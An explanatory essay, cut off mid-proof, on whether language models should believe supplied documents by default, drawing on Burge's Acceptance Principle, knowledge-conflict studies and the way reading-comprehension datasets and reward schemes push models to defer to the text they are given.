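# Should language models believe supplied documents by default? Burge's Acceptance Principle and reading-comprehension training

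## What does it mean for a language model to believe a document it is given?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, that the model uses to compute a likely continuation of any text it receives. Most people use these models as chat assistants, and they often ask for help with a document, such as a contract to summarise, search results to answer from, or a report to check. Models tend to treat the claims in these documents as true. Whether they should is partly a question about training. It is also a version of an old question on which philosophers disagree, about what gives a person the right to believe testimony, meaning any communication by which one party tells another that something is so.

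### Supplied documents and stored knowledge

A supplied document is text placed in a model's input for the model to use. A user may paste it in, a tool that opens files may return it, or a search system may fetch it. Researchers call this last arrangement retrieve-and-read. One component finds passages relevant to a question, and a second, called the reader, produces an answer from them. The model processes the document and the user's question as one sequence of text. Developers often add labels to show where a document begins and where it came from, but the labels are more text in the same sequence, and the computation itself does not compare the document with the world.

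The other source of answers is stored knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code-writing models, tests for it by removing the context from the input and asking the question alone. A conflict occurs when a supplied document and the model's stored knowledge give different answers.

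*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used way of making conflicts. The researchers started from gold passages, which the makers of a training or test question chose because they contain the answer marked correct. A program found the answer in each passage, identified what type of name it was, and replaced it with another name of a similar type. For example, in the gold passage for the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, the country declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered passage has "Taiwan" in place of "Germany", with the rest of the sentence unchanged, and "Taiwan" becomes the answer marked correct.

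The researchers then compared the model's answers before and after the change, counting only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage. In Longpre and colleagues' example, the model reads the altered passage and still answers "Germany". They considered this a fault because a model that ignores its documents cannot keep up with changes in the world. Other models, and the same model on other questions, give the answer in the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict between document and memory from two others that it does not study. Documents can contradict one another, and a model's stored knowledge can yield different answers when the same question is worded differently.

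### Three readings of the answer "Taiwan"

If the model answers "Taiwan", it may only be reporting the passage. A pupil who knows that the United States fought Germany will write "Taiwan" on a worksheet that includes the passage if the teacher wants an answer from the text. Her answer doesn't show that she has changed her mind about the war.

Philosophers of language draw the same distinction between reading a sentence aloud and asserting it, since only assertion commits the speaker to believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply this distinction when they judge other speakers. Someone who asserts "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" sounds absurd, while a pupil who reads the first half off a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment does not. Across 12 models, the share of answers accepting the sentence rose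 by an average of 53 percentage points when the speaker was reading aloud (40 points with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off), far more than for an ordinary control sentence. The result shows that models can distinguish reading aloud from asserting in other speakers, but it is weak evidence about how a model's own answers work, because the reasoning traces suggest that the models were applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox.

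*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that a model can report a passage without adopting it. The researchers trained a model to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from its weights. In one training example, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the passage has "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine". The correct output is Brazil from the passage and Ukraine from memory. On altered passages in the test set, the two answers matched in only about 18% of cases, compared with about 94% on unaltered ones. Because this model was trained to separate the two sources, an ordinary model's single answer may still blend them. But a model can clearly give the passage's answer without overwriting the stored one.

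A model may also go beyond reporting what the passage says and reason as if it were true. If asked which ocean the American troops had to cross, it would answer the Pacific. People often do this with thought experiments and exam problems, and they can stop whenever they like.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false claims in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, rather than 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model consistently used all but the most blatant false claims. But when the researchers told it that it had learned something false, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns, it often went back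 to the truth. They conclude that the model had not genuinely believed the claims.

That conclusion is a little quick. Both challenges gave the model a reason to doubt the claim, and a person who believed a newspaper story would also drop it on hearing that the paper had printed something false. So the collapse is what one would expect from pretence, but also from a real belief that yields to reasons. The better evidence is comparative. When the researchers trained the same kinds of claim into the weights, using thousands of synthetic articles, most of the claims survived the same challenges. Text in the input seems to have a looser hold on a model than training does. (The prompts were also the most persuasive that the researchers could find out of twenty, which is not how documents usually arrive.)

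The remaining possibility is that the model takes the passage to be true. It then gives "Taiwan" as a fact about the war, not just as what the passage says. It also relies on that answer in tasks where nobody has asked about the passage, and gives it up only for a reason. From here on, "believe" has this meaning. Saying that a model believes something describes a pattern in its behavior and implies nothing about inner experience. A model should give up a default belief when it has good evidence against it.

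The belief also lasts only as long as the document stays in the input. Supplying a document doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model will answer "Germany" again in a fresh conversation. If anything believes that the United States fought Taiwan, it is the model together with its current input. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, call this combination an instance and found that an instance's apparent beliefs can shift even while it reasons.

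### Why the answer alone does not settle it

A model that answers "Taiwan" may be reporting what the passage says, reasoning as if it were true, or believing it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. This is partly because the question is ambiguous. "Whom did the United States fight?", asked right after a passage on the subject, can be about the war or about the passage, and the person asking may not have decided which. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly notes that an altered passage raises a model's score on tasks that call for the passage and lowers it on tasks that call for stored knowledge.

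Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's answers without making them a better guide to what it believes. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rewrote altered passages as the words of a narrator, Bob, and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Among answers that matched either the stored fact or the altered one, the share giving the stored fact fell from 35.2% to 11.0% in the GPT-3.5 model they tested. The model followed the passage more often, but the question no longer asked about the world. The number of "Taiwan" answers is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often a model believes the passage than a measure of it.

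Researchers can do better in two ways. The first is to look at many responses at once. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) records a model's stated views and its choice of actions before and after it reads new material. Smolin and Wilder go further and treat a belief as one hidden number, a degree of confidence, that should predict all of a model's responses on a case. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. A single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well for the most capable models, but much less well for weaker ones. None of the three fields involved a false document, but the same method could test whether a model believes the altered passage. A researcher could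 ask it for a timeline of American wars, a bet, and a list of errors in a history textbook, then check whether the answers are consistent.

The other way is to examine the model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Ideally, a probe would show that "Taiwan" registers as false even while the model writes it. In the experiment with false claims in the system prompt, ordinary probes classed most of those claims as true, but a stricter probe could usually tell them from real facts.

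Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to a Gemma 3 model, including one in which the assistant comes to describe itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the model's internal signal for factuality reversed, so that it marked false answers as factual. The signal changed little on general science questions. Stories that were clearly science fiction had a much weaker effect. The researchers interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change of belief, and a probe reading taken after an altered passage could also reflect role-play.

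### Default credulity

Default credulity is a disposition to accept the claims in a supplied document even without any sign that the document is reliable. One answer cannot establish this disposition, because it concerns what a model would do across many documents. A model that answers "Taiwan" might have considered where the passage came from, how well it fits with other things the model can recall, and whether a second document agrees, and then mistakenly accepted the passage. Removing every sign of reliability distinguishes the two cases, because a credulous model will still accept the passage, while a model that weighs the evidence will hedge or look for corroboration.

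The Taiwan passage is a stricter test than the definition requires. The model's stored knowledge gives it a reason to doubt the passage, so a model could believe documents by default and still answer "Germany". The simplest test is a passage about something the model has no stored answer to, such as the year a small village built its bridge, from a source it has no particular reason to trust.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked for a similar difference inside models. They gave each model a premise, for example that New York lies in the northern hemisphere, labelled either correct or incorrect, and used probes to see how the label affected the model's confidence in a conclusion that depended on the premise. If the premise is labelled incorrect, a model that takes assertions at face value should become less sure that New York's shortest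 days fall in December, while a model that relies on its own estimate of the premise should ignore the label. Most results fell between the two. In the one pair of models that allowed the comparison, the version with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, leaned more towards taking assertions at face value. The models were small and are now old, so this is at most a hint. Credulity probably comes in degrees, as it does in people. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes human trust and scrutiny as two ends of one graded setting.

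### Two norms, and the need to believe documents at all

Whether a model is credulous is a factual question, separate from whether it should be. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) points out that AI systems mostly deal in testimony, meaning claims they cannot check directly. This puts them in a position that philosophers of testimony have studied in people, and that field has two competing norms.

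The philosopher Tyler Burge defends the Acceptance Principle, a norm that permits people to accept what someone presents as true unless there is a stronger reason not to.

Under the other norm, known as the positive-reasons view or reductionism about testimony, a hearer may accept a claim only if they have independent reasons to think the source reliable, and the absence of warning signs is not enough.

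Neither norm tells a model to disbelieve documents in general, and such a rule would be unworkable in ordinary use. A company's leave policy or a patient's blood results are usually not in a model's weights, so the model has to rely on the document. Only reporting what the document says would not help much either. An employee who asks how many days of leave she has left wants the model to calculate the answer from the policy, which means at least reasoning as if the policy were true, and she will act on the result.

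Questions about recent events require a model to believe the document in the full sense, because the person asking wants to know about the world and what the model learned in training stops at some date. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage identifying Elon Musk as the owner and chief executive of Twitter, which was accurate in early 2023, and asked who the chief executive was. The model answered Jack Dorsey, who held the post when its training data ended.

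Like the Taiwan passage, the Twitter passage conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, but here the passage was right. A model that always trusted its memory, or always trusted the passage, would therefore get one of the two cases wrong. Telling them apart takes further knowledge about the subject. Companies change their chief executives, so an old memory of who runs one is weak evidence against a newer document. The list of countries that fought in 1917 does not change, and Taiwan was then a Japanese colony, so nobody could have declared war on it separately.

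## What do reading-comprehension datasets reward?

A model would need training in which following a passage was sometimes a mistake to learn to treat the Twitter passage differently from the Taiwan passage. Reading-comprehension training includes almost no such cases. A reading-comprehension dataset is a collection of passages with questions about them, each with an answer marked correct. Developers use these datasets both to train models and to score them, so the way they build the datasets determines how a model is rewarded or penalized for following a passage.

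### How people build the datasets

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built the best-known example, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs. Paid crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph. They wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The result was 107,785 questions, and in every case the answer is a span, meaning a run of words copied from the passage. One record looks like this:

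| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Passage (extract) | "... any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity." |
| Question | "What causes precipitation to fall?" |
| Marked span | "gravity" |

In training, the passage and question become the input, and "gravity" becomes the target output. If the paragraph had wrongly named magnetism as the cause, a worker following the instructions would have highlighted "magnetism", because the job was to find the answer in the paragraph. A second group of workers answered the test questions again as a check. They could leave a question unmarked if no span answered it, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of the questions, but the instructions included no way to report that a paragraph was wrong.

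The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had just read the answers. For *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues instead used queries that people had typed into Google. They kept longer queries that returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results, and gave each question and page to one of about 50 annotators. The annotator first judged the question alone and rejected it if, for example, it was incomprehensible or rested on a clearly false presupposition. Otherwise, the annotator selected the first paragraph, table or list with enough information to infer the answer, and then the name or phrase within it that answered the question. If the page had no answer, the annotator marked the example as null.

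Of the 307,373 training examples, 49% have a marked paragraph or table and 36% also have a short answer. Annotators could reject a question that assumed something false, but they had no way to reject a page for being false. They averaged 80 seconds per example, which left little time to check a page against other sources. The quality check didn't test whether pages were accurate either. Four experts reviewed a sample of the marked answers by looking at the question and the selected passage, and accepted 90% of the longer ones.

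A null in Natural Questions means that a page happened not to answer a question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created such cases on purpose. They had noticed that models could do well on SQuAD by picking the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported it, because every passage contained an answer. So they paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a paragraph seemed to answer but did not. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty, but the paragraph says only that the treaty was about whale hunting, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. On these questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. They make up a third of the training examples in the combined dataset, SQuAD 2.0.

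The rule also applies to true answers. One of the paragraphs attributes the Black Death to a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. A model that gave the correct answer, Alexandre Yersin, would score 0. SQuAD 2.0 has examples that teach a model that a passage may not contain the answer, but none that teach it the passage may be false.

### The passage defines the correct answer

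Wikipedia contains errors, so a few of the passages in these datasets presumably give a wrong answer to the question asked, and the dataset marks that answer as correct. The label is either what the passage says or, in Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, a null. So no example pairs a passage that gives a wrong answer with the true answer, unless the passage contradicts itself and the worker happens to highlight the correct part.

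Null labels, which mark a question as unanswerable, do not identify false documents. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) annotates 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and a multilingual dataset with the reasons they had no answer. In some cases the search had not found an article containing the answer, and in others the question was too vague, rested on a false premise or needed facts from several places. These are problems with the search or the question. A page that confidently states something false still answers the question, so an annotator would mark its answer in the usual way.

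A dataset can take its answers from somewhere other than the passage. TriviaQA pairs questions and answers from online trivia quizzes with documents found afterwards by searching the web and Wikipedia. But as the SQuAD 2.0 paper notes, TriviaQA excludes documents that do not contain the quiz's answer. This would also have removed most documents that gave a wrong answer, which a model would need to see to learn that documents can be wrong.

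These labels also reward a model that only reports the passage as much as one that believes it.

### The answer with the lowest loss

The training loss shows how strongly such data favors the passage. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the marked answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained one of their baseline models with this loss, and they note that a model trained on such examples can, in principle, converge on the true frequencies of the labels.

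Consider only conflicts between the passage and the model's stored knowledge. Let *q* be the share of conflicts in which the marked answer is the passage's, and suppose that in the rest it is the stored one. The model gives probability *p* to the passage's answer and 1 − *p* to the stored answer. If it cannot tell one conflict from another, its average loss is

L(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

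The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *q*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum. The model therefore does best when the probability it gives the passage's answer equals the rate at which passages have matched the label.

| Probability on the passage's answer | Average loss if *q* = 1 | Average loss if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
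| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

With gold passages, *q* is 1, so any probability the model leaves on its stored answer increases the loss, and the loss is lowest when the model defers completely to the passage. With *q* = 0.9, the loss is lowest when the model gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.9, and a model that gives it 0.99 has a higher loss.

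The two cases also differ in whether noticing signs of reliability can lower the loss. Suppose half of the passages come from a source that always matches the label, and half from a source that matches it 80% of the time. Overall *q* is still 0.9, but a model that recognises the sources can set *p* to 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, which reduces its average loss from 0.325 to 0.250. When *q* is 1, no such sign can lower the loss, because a model that always defers already has a loss of zero. Training on gold passages therefore doesn't reward a model for learning what an unreliable document looks like. I think this matters more for models' credulity than the average level of deference does, because it separates accepting by default from weighing the evidence.

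The argument describes the best policy on the training data, but real training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from other text, and it stops short of the optimum. The argument also covers only cases where the passage conflicts with what the model remembers. A model that already remembers the marked answer can ignore the passage and lose nothing. This must happen often with questions about popular Wikipedia articles. The fewer conflicts the data contains, the weaker the pressure to defer, even when *q* is 1.

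Many question-answering systems also train on whatever passage the search system returns instead of a gold passage. The marked answer still comes from the dataset, so the passage may not contain it, and *q* falls below 1. When the answer is missing, the passage is usually about something else. The model therefore learns that search sometimes returns irrelevant passages, which is closer to what it would learn from SQuAD 2.0 than to learning that a relevant passage can be wrong.

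### Training on altered passages

Researchers can create conflicts if ordinary data contains too few. Longpre and colleagues used the method that turned Germany into Taiwan for training as well as testing. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guard of the gates of heaven. "Mary Quant" is now the marked answer, so training on this passage penalises a model for answering "Saint Peter". The researchers altered a copy of every retrieved passage that contained the original marked answer, which enlarged the training set by 25%.

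Their purpose was reasonable, since the models they tested often ignored the passage. But the change to the reward is larger than one would expect from the 25%. A model that answered every question truthfully would score well on SQuAD, because the passages are nearly always true, but it would get every answer wrong on the altered copies. Among the conflicts that the alterations create, *q* is 1, and the data trains the model to disregard its own knowledge, which is often the only sign that the passage is wrong.

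*DisentQA* (Neeman et al.) uses 30,653 altered examples alongside 85,540 unaltered ones. For the versions of the model that give a single answer, the only correct output for the passage placing Brazil next to Belarus is "Brazil". The version that gives two answers is an exception to the general pattern, because its training data pairs the false passage with the true answer, "Ukraine", as the correct answer from memory. But the passage's answer is still labeled "Brazil", and the data doesn't train the model to decide which of the two is right.

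*Context-DPO* (2024) describes a more direct version that uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make one of two responses to the same input more likely relative to the other. The input is an altered passage with a question. The preferred response reasons from the altered facts to the altered answer, while the rejected response, which the paper calls "stubborn", reasons from the real facts to the true answer. In ordinary training, the true answer becomes less likely because another answer becomes more likely, whereas here the model is shown the true answer as an example of what to avoid.

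### The same reward in current training

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so the best evidence on current practice comes from open research recipes. Most of these are for small models, with between one and eight billion parameters. They show that recent research still uses the reward, but not how much weight it has in training the largest models.

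Instruction tuning now combines reading comprehension with many other tasks. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined about 257,000 general instruction examples with 69,639 from Natural Questions, 153,725 from MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing queries, and 287,113 news articles with summaries. Each question came with up to five passages, at least one of which mentioned the marked answer. When the researchers later selected the model's best responses for further training, they gave faithfulness to the context twice the weight of task performance. For questions with short answers, they scored a response 1 for faithfulness if it appeared word for word in the passages and 0 if it did not, even if it was true.

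However, their prompts told the model not to include information beyond the passages. A model that follows this instruction does not show credulity by doing what the user asked. The reward would be a problem only if the model also relied solely on the passages when the prompt lacked this instruction and the user wanted to know about the world.

Recipes for fine-tuning models to use search results have an explicit connection to the older datasets. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) pairs questions that require combining several documents with their gold documents and with reasoning written by GPT-4o mini, which was given the correct answer. For a question about where the director of the film *Ronnie Rocket* was born, the reasoning goes from the film to David Lynch and from Lynch to Missoula, Montana. The reasoning always treats the documents as true, so the model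 practises building on their claims as well as copying them.

*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses about 110,000 questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. TriviaQA doesn't specify which passage answers each question, so the researchers chose the one that a relevance model ranked highest among those containing the answer's exact words. Selecting passages this way sets *q* to 1 by construction. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) draws 40,000 training examples from the same two datasets but supplies the top three retrieved passages, which may not contain the answer. Its *q* is probably lower, mainly because some searches fail.

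The largest change since 2018 is in the training method. Many recent recipes use reinforcement learning, often a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) applied GRPO to a public collection of 2.2 million examples and rewarded only the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It deliberately gave no reward for using the document, to test whether careful reading would emerge because it leads to correct answers.

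A reward for correct answers alone can push harder towards deference than log loss does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. In a conflict, the model's average reward is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which is a straight line in *p*. Whenever *q* is above one half, the line rises all the way to *p* = 1. With *q* = 0.9, a model that follows the passage 90% of the time earns 0.82, and one that always follows it earns 0.90. So data in which one passage in ten is wrong, which would leave some doubt under log loss, still rewards complete deference here unless the model can tell which passages are the bad ones. (Practical recipes often add terms that discourage certainty, which softens this.)

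Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that a model reasons from the document. *GRACE* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for answer accuracy. The model's answers improved, but the share of its reasoning that a second model judged faithful to the context fell from 67.7 to 63.6 on a 100-point scale. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly reports more unsupported reasoning behind correct answers. This fits the earlier point about memory, since a model gets the same reward if it reaches the marked answer without the passage. Both papers add rewards for each reasoning step that stays faithful to the context.

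Other training methods reward faithfulness in the final answer. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated question-answering data automatically and trained on it with three rule-based rewards, without human labelling. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) bases its reward on a prompt about whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". This reward explicitly puts the passage ahead of the truth, which in SQuAD was a side effect of how workers found answers.

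*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to defer to a document when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. A probe flags the contradicting statements, and training adds a loss term that grows when the model pays little attention to them. A careful reader would also look twice at such statements, but might then reject them. The paper's main tests of conflict count the document's altered answer as correct, so a model that looked closely at the false statement and rejected it would lose points.

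*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) again rewards abstention. It pairs each question with one context that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. With the insufficient context, the model is rewarded for abstaining and penalized for answering. With the sufficient context, a correct answer earns the most, and even a wrong answer earns more than abstaining. This scheme is close to SQuAD 2.0's, and it still has no case in which the context gives a clear but false answer.

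## Does training on gold passages make models defer to supplied text?

Only experiments can test the loss argument's prediction that training on gold passages makes models defer to supplied text. The experiments need to vary only the training passages, then count how often the model follows a passage that is wrong. Several groups have done roughly this since 2021, and their results support the claim that such training increases deference. It is less clear that the training is the source of deference, because models already follow supplied text to a considerable degree without it, and some common kinds of fine-tuning make them follow it less.

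### The memorization ratio

When Longpre and colleagues gave a model an altered passage, they sorted its answer into one of three groups. For the Taiwan passage, the model can give the original answer, "Germany", or the substitute, "Taiwan", or something else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ is the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

The ratio ranges from 0, for a model that never answers from memory, to 1, for a model that never uses the altered passage.

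The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and this group can be large. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) quotes the breakdown for one of Longpre's models, which gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time. Its ratio is 17/64, or 27%, but more than a third of its answers matched neither. Some of these were random phrases from the passage and others were made up. When a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". A low ratio therefore shows that a model rarely reverts to its stored answer, but not that it reliably follows the passage.

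The ratio's name also reflects a preference. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to give the substitute, so they treated every answer of "Germany" as a failure to read. For judging credulity, the same number has the opposite meaning, because a model that gives the substitute is repeating something false.

### Better passages, fewer remembered answers

The readers in this study were built on T5, a text-generating model from Google. Longpre and colleagues trained them on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. To vary passage quality, they trained some readers on the search system's top-ranked passage and others on lower-ranked ones. They used two search systems, one that matches words and one that matches learned representations of meaning. They scored each set of training passages by how often its passages contained the marked answer.

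With both search systems, the memorization ratio fell as this score rose. Training on gold passages reduced the ratio further, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to the reader learning to treat every passage as containing an answer. When a training passage lacks the answer, the reader can reduce its loss only by recalling the answer from memory, so training on poor passages leads it to rely on what it has memorized.

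Gold passages are expensive to collect, so the researchers instead added the altered passages described earlier to the training data. On questions from the Natural Questions training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Among answers that matched either candidate, the reader now gave the false one about 37 times as often as the true one.

This was a clear improvement by the researchers' own standard, and it also raised accuracy on unaltered test questions whose answers never appeared in training, from 32.9% to 40.0%. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles that was not used in training, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. It fell only on questions the reader had already seen, from 70.9% to 64.9%. A reader that depends more on its passages also reads true ones better, which is the main reason to train for deference.

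Longpre and colleagues' figures are weaker evidence about current models than they look. Before the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio was 29.5% on training questions and 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in training, but only 1.5% on test questions with new answers. So the remembered answers that competed with the passage came largely from fine-tuning. A current model knows a great deal from pretraining, and a passage might override that knowledge more or less easily.

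The readers also resisted some false passages, seemingly for good reason. In one test, the researchers replaced answers with names of the wrong type, so that one passage said the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or a number, the reader still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Longpre and colleagues note that a model may be right to doubt such a passage, and that this tendency could protect it against planted documents. Their remedy used plausible replacements of the right type, so it did not directly train this resistance away.

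### Many passages at once

Chen and colleagues objected that real systems rarely read a single passage. They studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5 reader that combines up to 100 retrieved passages before it answers. They replaced the answer in every passage at test time and computed the memorization ratio. Comparing readers that trained on different numbers of passages but received only one at test time helps isolate the effect of training.

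| Passages per question in training | Share of Natural Questions items whose passages contain the answer | Memorization ratio, Natural Questions | Memorization ratio, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 13.3% |

The reader relied less on memory as more of its training passages contained the answer, except at the last step. Longpre and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but the two groups differ over how often readers ignore their passages in practice. With 100 passages in both training and testing, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the heavy reliance on memory in the earlier study came from its single-passage design.

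In their comparison, the reader given more passages is more likely to have the answer among them, but it also has more text to combine. A second system, which considers each passage separately, had a memorization ratio of 13.5% even though its passages contained the answer 62.5% of the time. That ratio is much closer to the one-passage reader's than to the five-passage reader's. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading passages together itself discourages memorization.

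These readers' deference looks more like copying than belief. On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder gave an answer that appeared word for word in its passages 96.6% of the time, and 82.9% of the time when none of the passages contained the marked answer. Chen and colleagues also changed passages so they no longer supported the answer, for example from "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". The readers still returned these answers with high confidence. A reader that believed the new sentence would have no reason to answer "1995" when asked when the team last won its division.

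When only some of the passages contained the substitute answer, however, the readers tended to choose the answer that matched their stored knowledge.

### Supporting documents and misleading ones

These experiments compare passages that contain the answer with passages that don't, in models that are small and old by current standards. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) reports a more controlled version with five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It used multiple-choice exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, and kept a fifth of the questions in each subject for testing.

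Every training question came with eight "documents", each a single sentence written by a Gemini model. In one condition, all eight supported the correct answer; in another, four did and four came from a different subject; and in a third, all eight came from the different subject. For a psychology question about which illness resembles anxiety, a supporting document explains that hyperthyroidism produces an excess of thyroid hormones, while an irrelevant one describes how firms follow a dominant company's prices. The amount of text was about the same in every condition, and only its usefulness changed. The researchers trained the model only on the answers, so training did not reward it for reproducing or assessing the documents.

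At test time, each model answered questions with eight supporting documents, eight misleading ones, or none. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers in law and averaged over all four subjects.

| Fine-tuning | Law: misleading | Law: supporting | Law: none | Average: misleading | Average: supporting | Average: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 76.5% | 38.3% | 36.9% | 85.4% | 63.5% |
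| Questions without documents | 21.3% | 78.7% | 48.1% | 43.4% | 86.6% | 64.1% |
| 0 of 8 documents relevant | 24.0% | 77.6% | 46.4% | 43.0% | 86.3% | 64.7% |
| 4 of 8 relevant | 5.5% | 85.8% | 43.2% | 30.2% | 89.8% | 62.3% |
| 8 of 8 relevant | 4.4% | 86.3% | 38.8% | 28.5% | 89.8% | 58.4% |

In law, increasing the number of relevant documents in training from zero to eight cut accuracy with misleading documents from 24.0% to 4.4%. Accuracy with supporting documents rose from 77.6% to 86.3%, while accuracy without documents fell from 46.4% to 38.8%. For this model, accuracy with misleading documents fell in all four subjects, and it fell most in law. Averaged over subjects, it fell by between 14 and 18 points at every model size. Most of that fall had already happened with four relevant documents, so a model can learn to rely on supplied passages even when not all of its training passages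 are relevant.

The model already deferred to supplied text before any of this training (first row), answering only 13.1% of the law questions correctly with misleading documents, compared with 38.3% without documents. Fine-tuning on irrelevant documents, or on none, made it more resistant to misleading ones, so part of the fall from 24.0% to 4.4% only reverses that gain. Training on eight supporting documents made the model defer more than it had before tuning, lowering its accuracy with misleading documents by about nine points in law and eight on average.

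Some of that remaining fall reflects lost knowledge instead of greater deference. A model that knows fewer answers will do worse with misleading documents even if it defers to them no more than before. One way to correct for this is to measure how far accuracy drops from its level without documents when misleading ones are added. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average drop was 26.6 points before fine-tuning, 21.7 after training with irrelevant documents and 29.9 after training with supporting ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's average drop grew much more, from 20.6 points before fine-tuning to 32.4 after training with supporting documents.

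The misleading documents are also milder than the Taiwan passage. The researchers asked Gemini for plausible sentences that steer the reader towards a wrong option without naming it, so some of them may be true. According to one such sentence in the anxiety question, people may mistake long-term malaise for symptoms of an anxiety disorder. A model could reasonably accept that sentence and go wrong only by assuming that it was supplied because it pointed to the answer, as was true of every relevant document in training. The experiment therefore measures a model's trust in the selection of documents as well as in their claims.

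Lee, Yoon and colleagues, a separate group, reached similar results in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, which compared models trained with supplied context to models trained without it. Those trained with context attended to it more strongly, based their answers on it more often, and stored and used less knowledge in their weights.

### Why useful documents weaken stored knowledge

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain their results by noting that a model can reduce its training loss either by storing what a task requires in its weights or by reading it from the input. If reading is enough, training tends to change the weights that store facts less. A model trained this way has less stored knowledge to use when the documents are missing or misleading.

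They prove a limited version of the idea. Let *I*ₖ(*ρ*) be the smallest amount of information about the task that the weights must hold for the average error to stay at or below *ρ*, when the input is *k* tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If a longer input of *m* tokens contains the shorter one, then

*I*ₘ(*ρ*) ≤ *I*ₖ(*ρ*).

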